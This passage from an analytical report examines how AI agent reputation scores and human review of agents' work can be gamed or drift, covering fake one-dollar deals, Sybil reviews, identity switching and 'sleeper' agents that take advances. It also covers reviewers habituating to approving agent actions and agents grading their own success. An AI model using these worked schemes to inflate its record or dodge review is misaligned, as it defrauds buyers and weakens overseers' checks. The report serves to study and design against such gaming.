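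A higher score can therefore reflect both gaming and real gains. Suppose an agent's recorded success rate rises from 70% to 90% because it actually succeeds on 80% of its tasks and its checker wrongly passes half of the rest. A buyer who discovers the false successes might conclude that the agent has not improved, which would be as mistaken as believing the 90%. The buyer can't tell from the recorded rate alone how much of the rise is real. Deaths were useful for judging the four-hour target because the target did not reward hospitals for reducing them, and a buyer similarly needs a result that the operator gains nothing by inflating.

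## Raising task volume without adding value

Suppose a buyer orders ten market reports from an agent, and eight of them are good. The marketplace records 8 successes in 10 tasks, or 80%. The operator could instead have sold each report as four tasks: an outline, the research, a draft and a final edit. If each bad report had failed at only one of these stages, the marketplace would have recorded 38 successes in 40 tasks, or 95%, even though the buyer would still have eight good reports.

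Splitting the jobs raises both task volume and success rate. SwarmScore adds 12 points for each settled transaction, up to a cap, so splitting would give the agent 456 transaction points instead of 96.

The total value of an agent's work is the number of tasks multiplied by their average value. An operator can raise the number of tasks while lowering their average value by splitting jobs, doing work nobody needs, taking less care over each task, or recording deals that never served a real buyer.

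Splitting a job into smaller ones is sometimes good for the buyer. Someone who pays for a report in stages can stop after a bad outline and lose little, and programmers often prefer small changes because they are easier to review. Buyers can adjust for splitting if they can see the price or size of each past job, but not if they see only the number of jobs.

### Needless work and the token leaderboards

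In 2026, employees at Amazon and Meta competed over how much they used AI. Internal leaderboards ranked them by tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. AI companies charge by the token, so the count is easy to collect, but it measures AI use rather than the work produced.

Some Amazon staff had AI agents do unnecessary tasks to raise their token counts, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which cites the Financial Times. They created the agents with MeshClaw, an in-house tool whose agents could release code, sort email or use Slack. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Officially the counts did not affect performance reviews, but one employee said, "Managers are looking at it." Staff who believe this have a reason to inflate their counts even without a formal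 reward.

Amazon scrapped the scheme in May, the same month it began, according to *Amazon's failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) in the trade publication Human Resources Director. The article quotes no statement from Amazon, and The Decoder reports that the tracking began earlier in the year, so it is unclear how long the leaderboard lasted.

Meta's leaderboard, called "Claudeonomics" after Anthropic's Claude models, ranked the top 250 users and awarded badges such as "Token Legend", according to People Matters' *Meta launches AI leaderboard to track employees, then shuts it down*. Employees used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The heaviest user reached 281 billion, or more than 9 billion a day, which is far more than anyone could read. An agent may reprocess the same files at every step, and each pass adds to the count.

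According to The Week's *Tokenmaxxing*, staff increased their token use by running several agents at once on separate projects or by writing longer prompts. The article says a Meta employee created the leaderboard, but People Matters describes it as the company's own. Meta closed it within days, with a message saying that people had shared the data outside the company. The part of the message that People Matters quotes doesn't mention gaming. There is also less evidence of needless work at Meta than at Amazon, since The Decoder says only that Meta employees did something similar.

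People, rather than the agents, gamed these counts. The agents did the tasks employees gave them, and none of the reports suggests that an agent knew about the rankings or tried to climb them.

Sonya Huang, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, defended token counts, telling The Wall Street Journal that "we all should be tokenmaxxing" because the important thing is whether employees have fully adopted AI. A token count can help identify employees who don't use AI at all, since they use no tokens. But a high count doesn't distinguish an employee who has automated a useful process from one whose agents are summarising old emails that nobody will read.

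### Less care for each item

An agent can also finish more tasks by spending less time on each. Suppose it succeeds on 90% of reports when it spends an hour on each, and on 75% when it spends half an hour. In 20 hours, it would produce 18 good reports and 2 bad ones at the slower pace, or 30 good and 10 bad at the faster pace. SwarmScore would give it 216 transaction points for the slower pace and 360 for the faster one. If buyers won a dispute over every bad report, AbbaBaba, which deducts 3 points for each lost dispute, would give it 12 points for the slower pace and none for the faster one.

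The better setting for buyers depends on how much a bad report costs them, which neither task volume nor success rate measures. If a good report is worth $100 and a bad one costs the buyer $50, the faster setting produces $2,500 in net value and the slower one produces $1,700. If a bad report costs $300, the faster setting produces no net value and the slower one produces $1,200. The two settings are equal when a bad report costs $150.

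Patent offices face the same trade-off, because examiners have limited hours to search for earlier inventions and decide whether each application deserves a patent. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners at the US patent office through promotions that reduced the time allowed per application. After these promotions, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. The examiners' added experience is a poor explanation for the weaker patents, though it could explain why they work faster.

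The examiners' output would look better on a simple count, because each was deciding more applications per year. The cost falls mostly on other people, who may have to pay for licences or go to court over a patent the office should have refused.

A similar loss of attention may be happening in software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured the share of pull requests that were formally reviewed by a person other than the author in public AI projects from 224 organisations. For changes without signs of AI use, the share stayed at about 80%. For changes from "fleet operators", apparently people who run many coding agents, it fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Changes made with AI also had fewer reviews overall, but this gap disappeared when the study weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors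 account for much of it.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month, which gave engineers a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

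Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting it with coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Two alternative methods gave smaller effects of adopting AI, one of them not statistically significant. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

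He and colleagues found little sign of work being split into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Line counts alone could be misleading, because AI tools may write longer code for the same change. But the number of files in each pull request hardly changed, and splitting would normally reduce it.

The extra work wasn't mostly routine maintenance either. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, bug fixes per developer had risen 2.6 times and new features 2.1 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Maintenance rose about as much as the total. The timing also counts against gaming. Developers could have started splitting their work as soon as they heard about the target, but output changed little then and grew as each of them used AI for longer.

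These checks make gaming an unlikely explanation for most of the increase. He and colleagues acknowledge that the checks don't show how valuable the added code was. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Developers opened more pull requests for bug fixes after merging AI-written work, but pull requests for new features rose by about as much, so the developers may simply have been busier.

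The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as roughly stable. This rate is weak evidence of quality because the company had changed how it reviewed code. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Since the number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, the number that no person reviewed must have risen roughly ninefold.

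The same company shows how far a token leaderboard can exaggerate output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on its main AI coding tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied the effects of AI at stages closer to the user, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately.

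Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180% and pull requests by about 150%, but the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50% and the number of releases (packaged versions of a program for people to use) by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues also tracked new apps in Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose sharply in the App Store and the Chrome Web Store, mildly in Google Play and little in SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The data can't show whether this is because many of these apps are poor or because people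 need longer to find the good ones.

The gap between commits and releases doesn't require anyone to be gaming. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to human work that AI hasn't sped up, such as reviewing changes and launching products. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human effort. If both inputs have equal weight, an assumption made only for illustration, the output of a stage is

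Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code arriving and H is human effort, and both start at 1. If X rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited amount of code could not raise it above 1.26.

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Both found a large rise in pull requests. The study by He and colleagues tracked output only as far as merged code, while Demirer and colleagues also measured releases and users, which increased much less. The two studies also covered different software. Demirer and colleagues relied mainly on public projects and consumer apps, so their figures may not apply to a company that sells software to other businesses.

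| Outcome measure | Result | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 2.09 times (He and colleagues); about 2.5 times (Demirer and colleagues) | More proposed changes | Splitting and needless changes |
| Size of pull requests | Median rose from 35 to 61 lines | Splitting | Code that is longer than necessary |
| Merge rate | Fell from 91% to 85% | Work that reviewers turn away | Bad work that reviewers let through |
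| Reversals and follow-up fixes | No clear increase | Faults that someone notices quickly | Slow failures and code that is hard to maintain |
| Releases | Up 30% | Work that reaches a finished version | How useful each version is |
| Early downloads and ratings | No increase | Whether the public uses new apps | Good apps that people find later, and internal software |

Measures lower in the table are generally closer to what a buyer wants, but they take longer to collect and depend on more than the developer's work. For example, an app can fail because of bad marketing. The number of releases can also be inflated, because a team that gains from a higher count could release smaller updates more often.

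### Deals without a real buyer

The added changes in the coding studies were real, but an agent's operator can also record deals that serve nobody by posing as a buyer and paying the agent. If the marketplace charges 10%, fifty one-dollar deals would cost the operator $5 in fees, plus the agent's running costs.

Stone's SwarmScore draft gives payments more weight than browser sessions on the grounds that escrow-backed transactions have higher stakes. But a $1 payment adds as many points as a $10,000 one. Weighting transactions by value would make fake ones more expensive.

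Online shops were buying fake orders long before anyone scored AI agents on task volume. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation*, infiltrated five underground markets where sellers hired people to pose as customers. Over two months they found more than 11,000 sellers posting about 219,000 fake purchase tasks. Sellers who used these markets could build a reputation at least ten times faster than honest ones, and the shopping platform caught and penalised only 2.2% of them. An agent's operator could use software to pose as customers instead of hiring people.

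The registries that follow ERC-8004, the proposed blockchain standard for agents, provide more recent evidence, though of fake reviews rather than fake sales. These registries ban an agent's owner from rating it, but the ban covers only the owner's registered addresses, so the owner can put a little money in a new wallet and submit a review from there. Using many wallets to pose as many reviewers is called a Sybil attack. To look for such attacks, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* traced where each reviewer's wallet got its first money and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source.

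| Up to 13 May 2026 | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A real customer might not attach proof of payment, so the study also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent a payment in the digital currency that agents there commonly accept, and only 6.2% had. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

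The share of flagged reviewers is less certain than the lack of evidence for deals, because unrelated people who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange could also share a first source of funds. Among agents that also had other reviews, flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. Many flagged reviews came from accounts that went through long lists of agents, giving each the same scores and labels. This looks automated, but some of it could come from services that test agents in bulk rather than from owners promoting their own agents.

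The study doesn't show that anyone lost money by trusting these scores. The sums were still small: among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received about $0.70. Even so, that was 259 times the cost of a review that could push the agent's score above 90.

### Many names under one owner

An operator who can register many agents can produce a good record without fake customers. Suppose an operator launches 20 copies of an agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks, and each copy does ten real tasks. There is about a 90% chance that at least one copy succeeds on all ten. The operator can advertise that copy and retire the others, and a buyer who sees only that copy can't tell that it was one of 20.

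Registering many agents is easy on the ERC-8004 registries. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, and the top 1% of wallets own 58.5% of all registered agents. This doesn't prove that one party is posing as many, because some platforms register agents for their customers. An account linked to one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses.

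However, the number of registered agents is a poor measure of activity. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid registration file and a declared service that a buyer could try to use.

An operator can also abandon a bad record and start again under a new name. The security company Halborn warns of this in a post promoting its services, but gives no data on how often it happens. The benefit of a new name depends partly on the starting score. Remno starts new agents at 50 out of 100, so an agent with 30 points would gain 20 by registering again, if nothing linked it to its old name. SwarmScore starts new agents at zero, which removes this immediate gain.

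An agent can eventually score higher under a new name, even though the new name starts at zero. Suppose an agent has failed half of its first 100 browser sessions, and so has 200 SwarmScore session points, and the operator then fixes the fault so that the agent never fails again. After *k* more sessions, and before the old ones expire, the old name would have 400 × (50 + *k*)/(100 + *k*) points. A new name would have 4*k* points, up to a maximum of 400. The new name would have the higher score after 71 sessions.

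Renaming an agent after fixing a fault doesn't necessarily mislead buyers, because the old record describes an agent that no longer works that way. But an operator can just as easily rename an agent that still has the fault, and the new name then hides the fault from buyers, who need to know about it.

Operators could also buy a good reputation. ERC-8004 identities are transferable tokens, and reviews attach to the identity, so someone who buys one gets the previous owner's reviews even when running a different agent.

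### What fifty one-dollar deals can buy

Under SwarmScore, an operator can use a fabricated record to get paid before its agent delivers any work. Fifty settled one-dollar deals earn the agent 600 points, enough to receive 48% of the price of its next job up front. If the operator also runs 85 verified browser sessions, which can be very simple, the score rises to 940 and the share held until delivery falls to its minimum of 25%. The agent would then receive $7,500 up front on a $10,000 job.

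If the agent then delivers nothing, the buyer disputes the job and the marketplace has $2,500 left to return. The dispute barely lowers the agent's score, because the agent has still succeeded in 50 of 51 transactions.

| Agent's record | Score | Paid before delivery on the next $10,000 job |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 0 | $0 |
| 50 one-dollar deals | 600 | $4,800 |
| The same deals and 85 verified sessions | 940 | $7,500 |
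| The same record, then one disputed $10,000 job | 928 | $7,424 |
| The same record, then ten disputed $10,000 jobs | 840 | $6,720 |

The operator would collect about $71,000 in advances over those ten jobs, assuming that the marketplace doesn't suspend the agent and nobody recovers the money. If the operator accepted all ten jobs before the first dispute, it would collect $75,000, because the formula doesn't count unfinished jobs. It could then abandon the name.

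*AgentValve* criticises reputation scores because they don't limit how much the buyer can lose when a program turns a score directly into a payment decision. A cap on the advance would limit the loss whatever the agent's score.

Checking for fake buyers would not fully solve the problem, because an operator could do fifty honest one-dollar jobs for fifty real customers, satisfy all of them, and then take the same $7,500. Halborn calls agents that build a genuine record for this purpose "sleeper agents".

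## When a high score brings less checking

A company that runs an agent on its own systems usually checks every task at first, then checks less as the agent's record gets longer. If it counts unchecked tasks as successes, checking less raises the success rate, even if the agent stays the same and everyone involved is honest.

Suppose reviewers catch every failure among the tasks they check. Let *p* be the agent's true success rate, and let *a* now stand for the share of its tasks that someone reviews. A share 1 − *p* of the tasks fail, and reviewers find a share *a* of those failures. Every other task counts as a success, so

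recorded success rate = 1 − *a*(1 − *p*)

The table applies this to an agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks. The last column shows its recorded rate if a fault then lowers its true rate to 60%.

| Share of tasks reviewed | Recorded rate (true rate 80%) | Unnoticed failures per 100 tasks | Recorded rate (true rate 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0 | 60% |
| 50% | 90% | 10 | 80% |
| 10% | 98% | 18 | 96% |

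With full review, the fault lowers the recorded success rate by 20 points. When reviewers check only a tenth of the tasks, it lowers the rate by 2 points, which could be mistaken for chance. An agent that fails 40% of its tasks under this lighter review also looks slightly better than one that fails 5% under full review.

### Rules that tie review to the score

Suppose the company reviews every task while an agent's recorded success rate is below 80%, half of them once it reaches 80%, and a tenth once it reaches 90%. An agent with a true rate of 80% moves to half review, and its recorded rate rises to 90% because half its failures go unrecorded. It then qualifies for the lightest review, and its recorded rate rises to 98%. A manager would see better results after each cut in checking and conclude that the cuts were justified. The "earned autonomy" policy for English hospitals carried a similar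 risk, because it offered less inspection to the trusts with the most stars.

A more gradual rule can have the same effect. Suppose the company sets each month's review share at four times the previous month's recorded failure rate, up to 100%. An agent with a true success rate of 80% shows a 20% failure rate in the first month, so reviewers check 80% of its tasks in the second and find failures in 16% of all tasks. The review share and the recorded failure rate both shrink by a fifth every month. By the tenth month, reviewers check about 13% of the tasks and the recorded success rate is 97%.

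An agent with a true success rate of 70% never gets less checking under this rule, because four times its 30% failure rate is more than 100%. The threshold is a true rate of 75%. Two agents with true rates of 74% and 76% are almost equally good, but the first agent's recorded rate will stay at 74% while the second's slowly approaches 100%.

It makes sense to review a good agent less. A hundred reviews will catch about two failures from an agent that succeeds 98% of the time, and about twenty from one that succeeds 80%. The problem is counting the unreviewed tasks as successes. If the company picked its tenth of the tasks at random and calculated the success rate from those alone, it would still get about 80%.

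### Early luck and newcomers

An agent's early luck normally averages out over more tasks, but lighter review can keep its recorded success rate high. Suppose a company reviews an agent's first 20 tasks and, if at least 18 succeed, reviews only one in ten after that, counting unreviewed tasks as successes. About 21% of agents with a true success rate of 80% would qualify for lighter review. After another 200 tasks, an agent that started with 18 successes would have a recorded rate of about 97%, compared with about 81% under full review.

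Early results also affect which agents get more work. Suppose a program gives each new agent three trial jobs and keeps only those that succeed at all three. It would drop 27% of agents with a true success rate of 90% and keep 51% of those with a true rate of 80%. Later jobs can reveal that a weaker agent was kept by mistake, if someone checks them, but a better agent that was dropped gets no more jobs, so its record stays at two out of three or worse. This is a form of cumulative advantage, in which an early lead brings more opportunities to extend that lead.

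Volume requirements make it harder for new agents to get started. Under SwarmScore, an agent that never fails and has completed 100 browser sessions still needs 25 paid jobs to reach 700 points. If every buyer hid agents with fewer than 700 points, the agent could never get its first paid job. It depends on buyers willing to hire agents below 700, perhaps at a discount. Even if the agent is good, its operator also has a reason to buy the first 25 jobs itself.

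Once a seller has customers, its record can become informative quite quickly. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) used eBay data to fit a model of how buyers rate sellers, and found that after 25 transactions, ratings could identify a seller's type with more than 95% accuracy. But this result depends on how eBay's buyers rate, and might not hold on a site that records a buyer's silence as approval.

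### How often people review agents' work

The best data on review come from public software projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Other agents were the only reviewers for another 23%, so a person left a review on about 16%. Some maintainers may have read the changes without leaving a comment.

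Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) gives separate figures for individual agents. It counts a merged pull request as reviewed only if a person other than the author reviewed it.

| Agent | Pull requests merged | Merged ones with a human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 91.5% | 33.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 87.1% | 38.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Cursor | 66.4% | 87.5% |
| Devin | 61.3% | 41.7% |
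| Jules | 43.3% | 37.5% |

The agent with the highest merge rate had the least human review, as one would expect if success led to less checking. But Devin and Jules had low merge rates and little human review, and the review figures come from only 230 merged pull requests, 44.3% of which had no human reviewer. Amplifying (2026) put that share at 54.5% in a later sample of 268, from July and August 2026, but a different mix of projects could explain the rise.

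Other evidence suggests that AI-generated code does not always get less checking. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), among projects with pull requests from agents, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Many changes may get no review while the rest get a fairly thorough one.

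A low rate of review doesn't necessarily result from a good record. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), projects merged up to 84.8% of AI-assisted pull requests from developers who owned none of the project's code, compared with about 73% from developers who owned some.

It is hard to tell from merge rates which agent is better when almost everything gets merged. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studies what happened when a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. Most Fable 5 users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Having Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

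Hua concludes that the better benchmark score did not lead to more finished work. But in a sample of 2,019 of these pull requests, developers had merged 95% of their own, and 90% had no approval from any other account. In a separate comparison of model upgrades, developers already had 94.5% of their pull requests merged before they switched models. A better model could hardly raise that figure, and developers who merge their agent's work with little checking might not notice a worse model.

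### Reviewers who approve more over time

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. The reviewers approved 30.1% of these pull requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. In the same projects, approval of human work fell over a similar period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

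Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were getting used to approving, rather than learning that the agents deserved it. Their main reason is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. This is weak evidence, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults will also approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they acknowledge that the agents may have improved.

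Evidence on how the code fared after merging is also mixed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research by Rahman and Shihab, who found that people modify agents' code less often than human code, but that when they do, it is more often to correct the code than to adapt it to new needs. Fewer modifications could mean that the code is good, or that nobody has looked at it again.

Anthropic has tested reviewers' attention more directly. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before each action, and users approve 97% of these requests (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about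 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

The right answer was known here, so better work by the agent can't explain the fall. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the least careful from the start. Anthropic was using the results to argue for replacing these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly.

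Anthropic's earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), gives a more favourable picture of experienced users. New users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for problems. This is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show how many problems they missed.

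### Trust carried over to harder tasks

People often give an agent harder work once it has done well on routine work, although its routine record may not show how well it will handle harder tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 98% of routine tasks and 60% of hard ones. After several hundred routine tasks, the company reviews only a tenth of its work and starts giving it hard tasks. If unreviewed tasks count as successes, the recorded success rate is 99.8% for routine tasks and 96% for hard ones. The company would see a small drop and might conclude that the agent was ready for hard work, even though it was failing 40% of the hard tasks.

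Anthropic found that on its public interface for developers, a person was involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. It suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may bring more of the complex tasks. Neither explanation depends on anyone having looked at a score, but either would mean that agents get less supervision on the tasks they are more likely to fail.

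Claude Code makes up for some of the reduced checking by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. The immediate stakes were also mostly low, since only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled among Anthropic's own staff between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its models can handle more freedom than users give them. The models may well have improved, but Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded. If it missed faults that a person would have caught, fewer interventions could have let more faults through without lowering the recorded success rate.

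Some projects seem to decide what to review by its apparent risk. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, projects that merged work without review did so for 25% of agents' bug fixes and 69% of their changes to tests. A bad test does less immediate harm than a bad fix, but a weak test that nobody reviewed can let many faulty changes through if the project uses it to check an agent's later work.

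### Rising ratings and silent buyers

Marketplaces where people hire other people have a longer history of scores that drift upwards. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large website where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and data entry. The share of workers who received a five-star rating grew from 33% to 85% in six years. From employers' written comments, Filippas and colleagues estimated that more than half of the rise in average ratings came from lower standards rather than greater satisfaction. For example, employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

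The website had also begun asking employers for a private rating, which neither the worker nor future employers could see. Average private ratings fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave at least four stars.

Ten months later, the website started showing future employers each worker's average private rating. New private ratings began to rise at once, though the tone of the written comments changed little. Workers still couldn't tell who had given which rating, so fear of retaliation doesn't explain the rise well. Filippas and colleagues think employers didn't want to hurt workers' chances of getting jobs. As bad ratings became rarer, each one did more damage, which made employers even more reluctant to give them.

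Buyers may feel less sympathy for an agent's operator than for a freelancer they have worked with, and Filippas and colleagues expect less rating inflation in impersonal settings such as product reviews. But counting silence as success doesn't depend on sympathy, and eBay had this problem with human sellers. The median eBay seller had 100% positive ratings and the seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21%, according to figures Filippas and colleagues take from Nosko and Tadelis.

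In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), Nosko and Tadelis argued that many unhappy eBay buyers leave no rating. They therefore scored each seller by dividing its positive ratings by its total sales. If two sellers each have 100 sales and no negative ratings, but one has 80 positive ratings and the other has 50, both have a 100% positive record, but they score 80% and 50% on this measure. Nosko and Tadelis found that buyers were more likely to return to eBay after buying from a seller who scored well.

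A marketplace for agents could similarly measure the share of jobs that buyers actively approved. This would understate the true success rate, but it could still help to compare agents that do similar work for similar buyers. eBay's sellers had no reason to chase Nosko and Tadelis's measure because they couldn't see it. If a marketplace published the share of approved jobs, though, operators could raise it by pestering satisfied buyers for approval.

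## Scoring rules that are harder to game

A marketplace that shows buyers a score also shows it to operators, who can then work out how to raise it. A better formula can still help, because some are harder to game than others. Researchers have tested several scoring improvements with AI agents and language models, mostly on benchmarks where no operator stood to win or lose work. Other improvements are untested proposals or ordinary statistical methods that a marketplace could adopt.

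### Adjusting for difficulty

The simplest adjustment is to calculate what each agent would have scored on the same mix of tasks. Agent A succeeded on 95% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones, while agent B succeeded on 90% and 60%. B still had the higher overall rate because most of its tasks were easy. If easy and hard tasks each count for half, A gets 82.5% and B gets 75%.

The adjusted scores are imprecise because half of each depends on only 20 tasks, the easy ones for A and the hard ones for B. The 7.5-point difference between the scores has a standard error of about 6.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

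Someone also has to choose the mix of easy and hard tasks. A beats B under any mix, but suppose agent C succeeds on 99% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and agent D on 90% and 65%. D is ahead with an equal mix, and C is ahead if more than 62.5% of the tasks are easy. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove that an even spread across difficulty levels is the safest choice for someone who has no idea at which levels two models differ. They don't claim that it is best for everyone, and a buyer who knows what work is coming should use that mix instead. Of the 25 benchmarks they examined, 10 deviated from an even spread by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range.

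Real tasks don't divide neatly into easy and hard. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each agent together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

An agent has a 50% chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance if its ability is one unit above the difficulty. A program estimates abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the recorded results. An agent that solves half of a hard set of tasks therefore gets a higher ability estimate than one that solves half of an easy set.

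This works only if different agents attempt some of the same tasks. If each job goes to a single agent, a failure could mean that the job was hard or that the agent was weak. When every agent does every task, the model adds little to the ranking. *CWE-bench* (2026) applied the model to 250 security tasks that each agent had attempted four times, and the ranking was the same as under the plain success rate. The estimates for the top four agents, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were too close to separate.

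A marketplace could instead predict a job's difficulty from its description. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) tested such predictions on four coding benchmarks. It measured how often its model gave a successful attempt a higher predicted chance of success than a failed one. Guessing would achieve 50%. On SWE-bench Verified, the figure was 84% when the model could use the tests and the correct solution, and 79% when it had only the problem description. Using each agent's average success rate alone gave 72%. On two benchmarks new to the model, the figure was between 67% and 74%, even with the tests and solutions.

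### How operators could inflate difficulty

An operator that can label its own tasks has an incentive to label them hard. Suppose B's operator relabels half of B's 80 easy tasks as hard, and B succeeded on 90% of each half. B's recorded success rate on hard tasks rises from 60% to 80%, and its adjusted score rises to 85%, which puts it ahead of A.

Medicare has had this problem in its Medicare Advantage programme, which pays private insurers a fixed sum for each member. The sum is higher for members with more recorded illnesses, so that insurers have less reason to avoid sick people. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure, for whom an insurer gets $10,943 a year. If the insurer searches his medical records and adds a diagnosis of morbid obesity, it gets $12,911,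 or 18% more. The diagnosis may be correct, and KFF notes that thorough recording isn't necessarily fraud.

According to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, members' risk scores in 2024 were about 14% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. Although the government has revised the formula and cuts every insurer's scores by 5.9%, MedPAC expects the remaining difference to cost $22 billion in 2026. It expects another $57 billion in extra payments because people whose care costs less than their scores predict are more likely to join. Insurers don't cause all of this, but an operator who can tell which jobs rated hard are actually easy could produce the same effect on purpose.

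Estimating difficulty from results removes the operator's label, but operators can still game the estimates. An operator could register several throwaway agents, have them fail certain tasks so that the tasks look hard, and then have its main agent succeed on them. The estimates can also be wrong without any gaming. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that estimated difficulty can reflect how strict or feasible a task is, or how familiar it is to the agents. For example, a task whose tests reject good work will look hard.

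An imperfect adjustment may still improve the work. David Cutler and his co-authors studied New York's heart surgery reports from 1991 to 1999 and found that hospitals identified as poor performers later had lower death rates, adjusted for how ill their patients were. These hospitals also lost relatively healthy patients to competitors, so they probably did not improve their figures by attracting easier cases. However, hospitals with unusually bad results tend to improve somewhat anyway as their luck returns to normal.

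### Assigning some tasks at random

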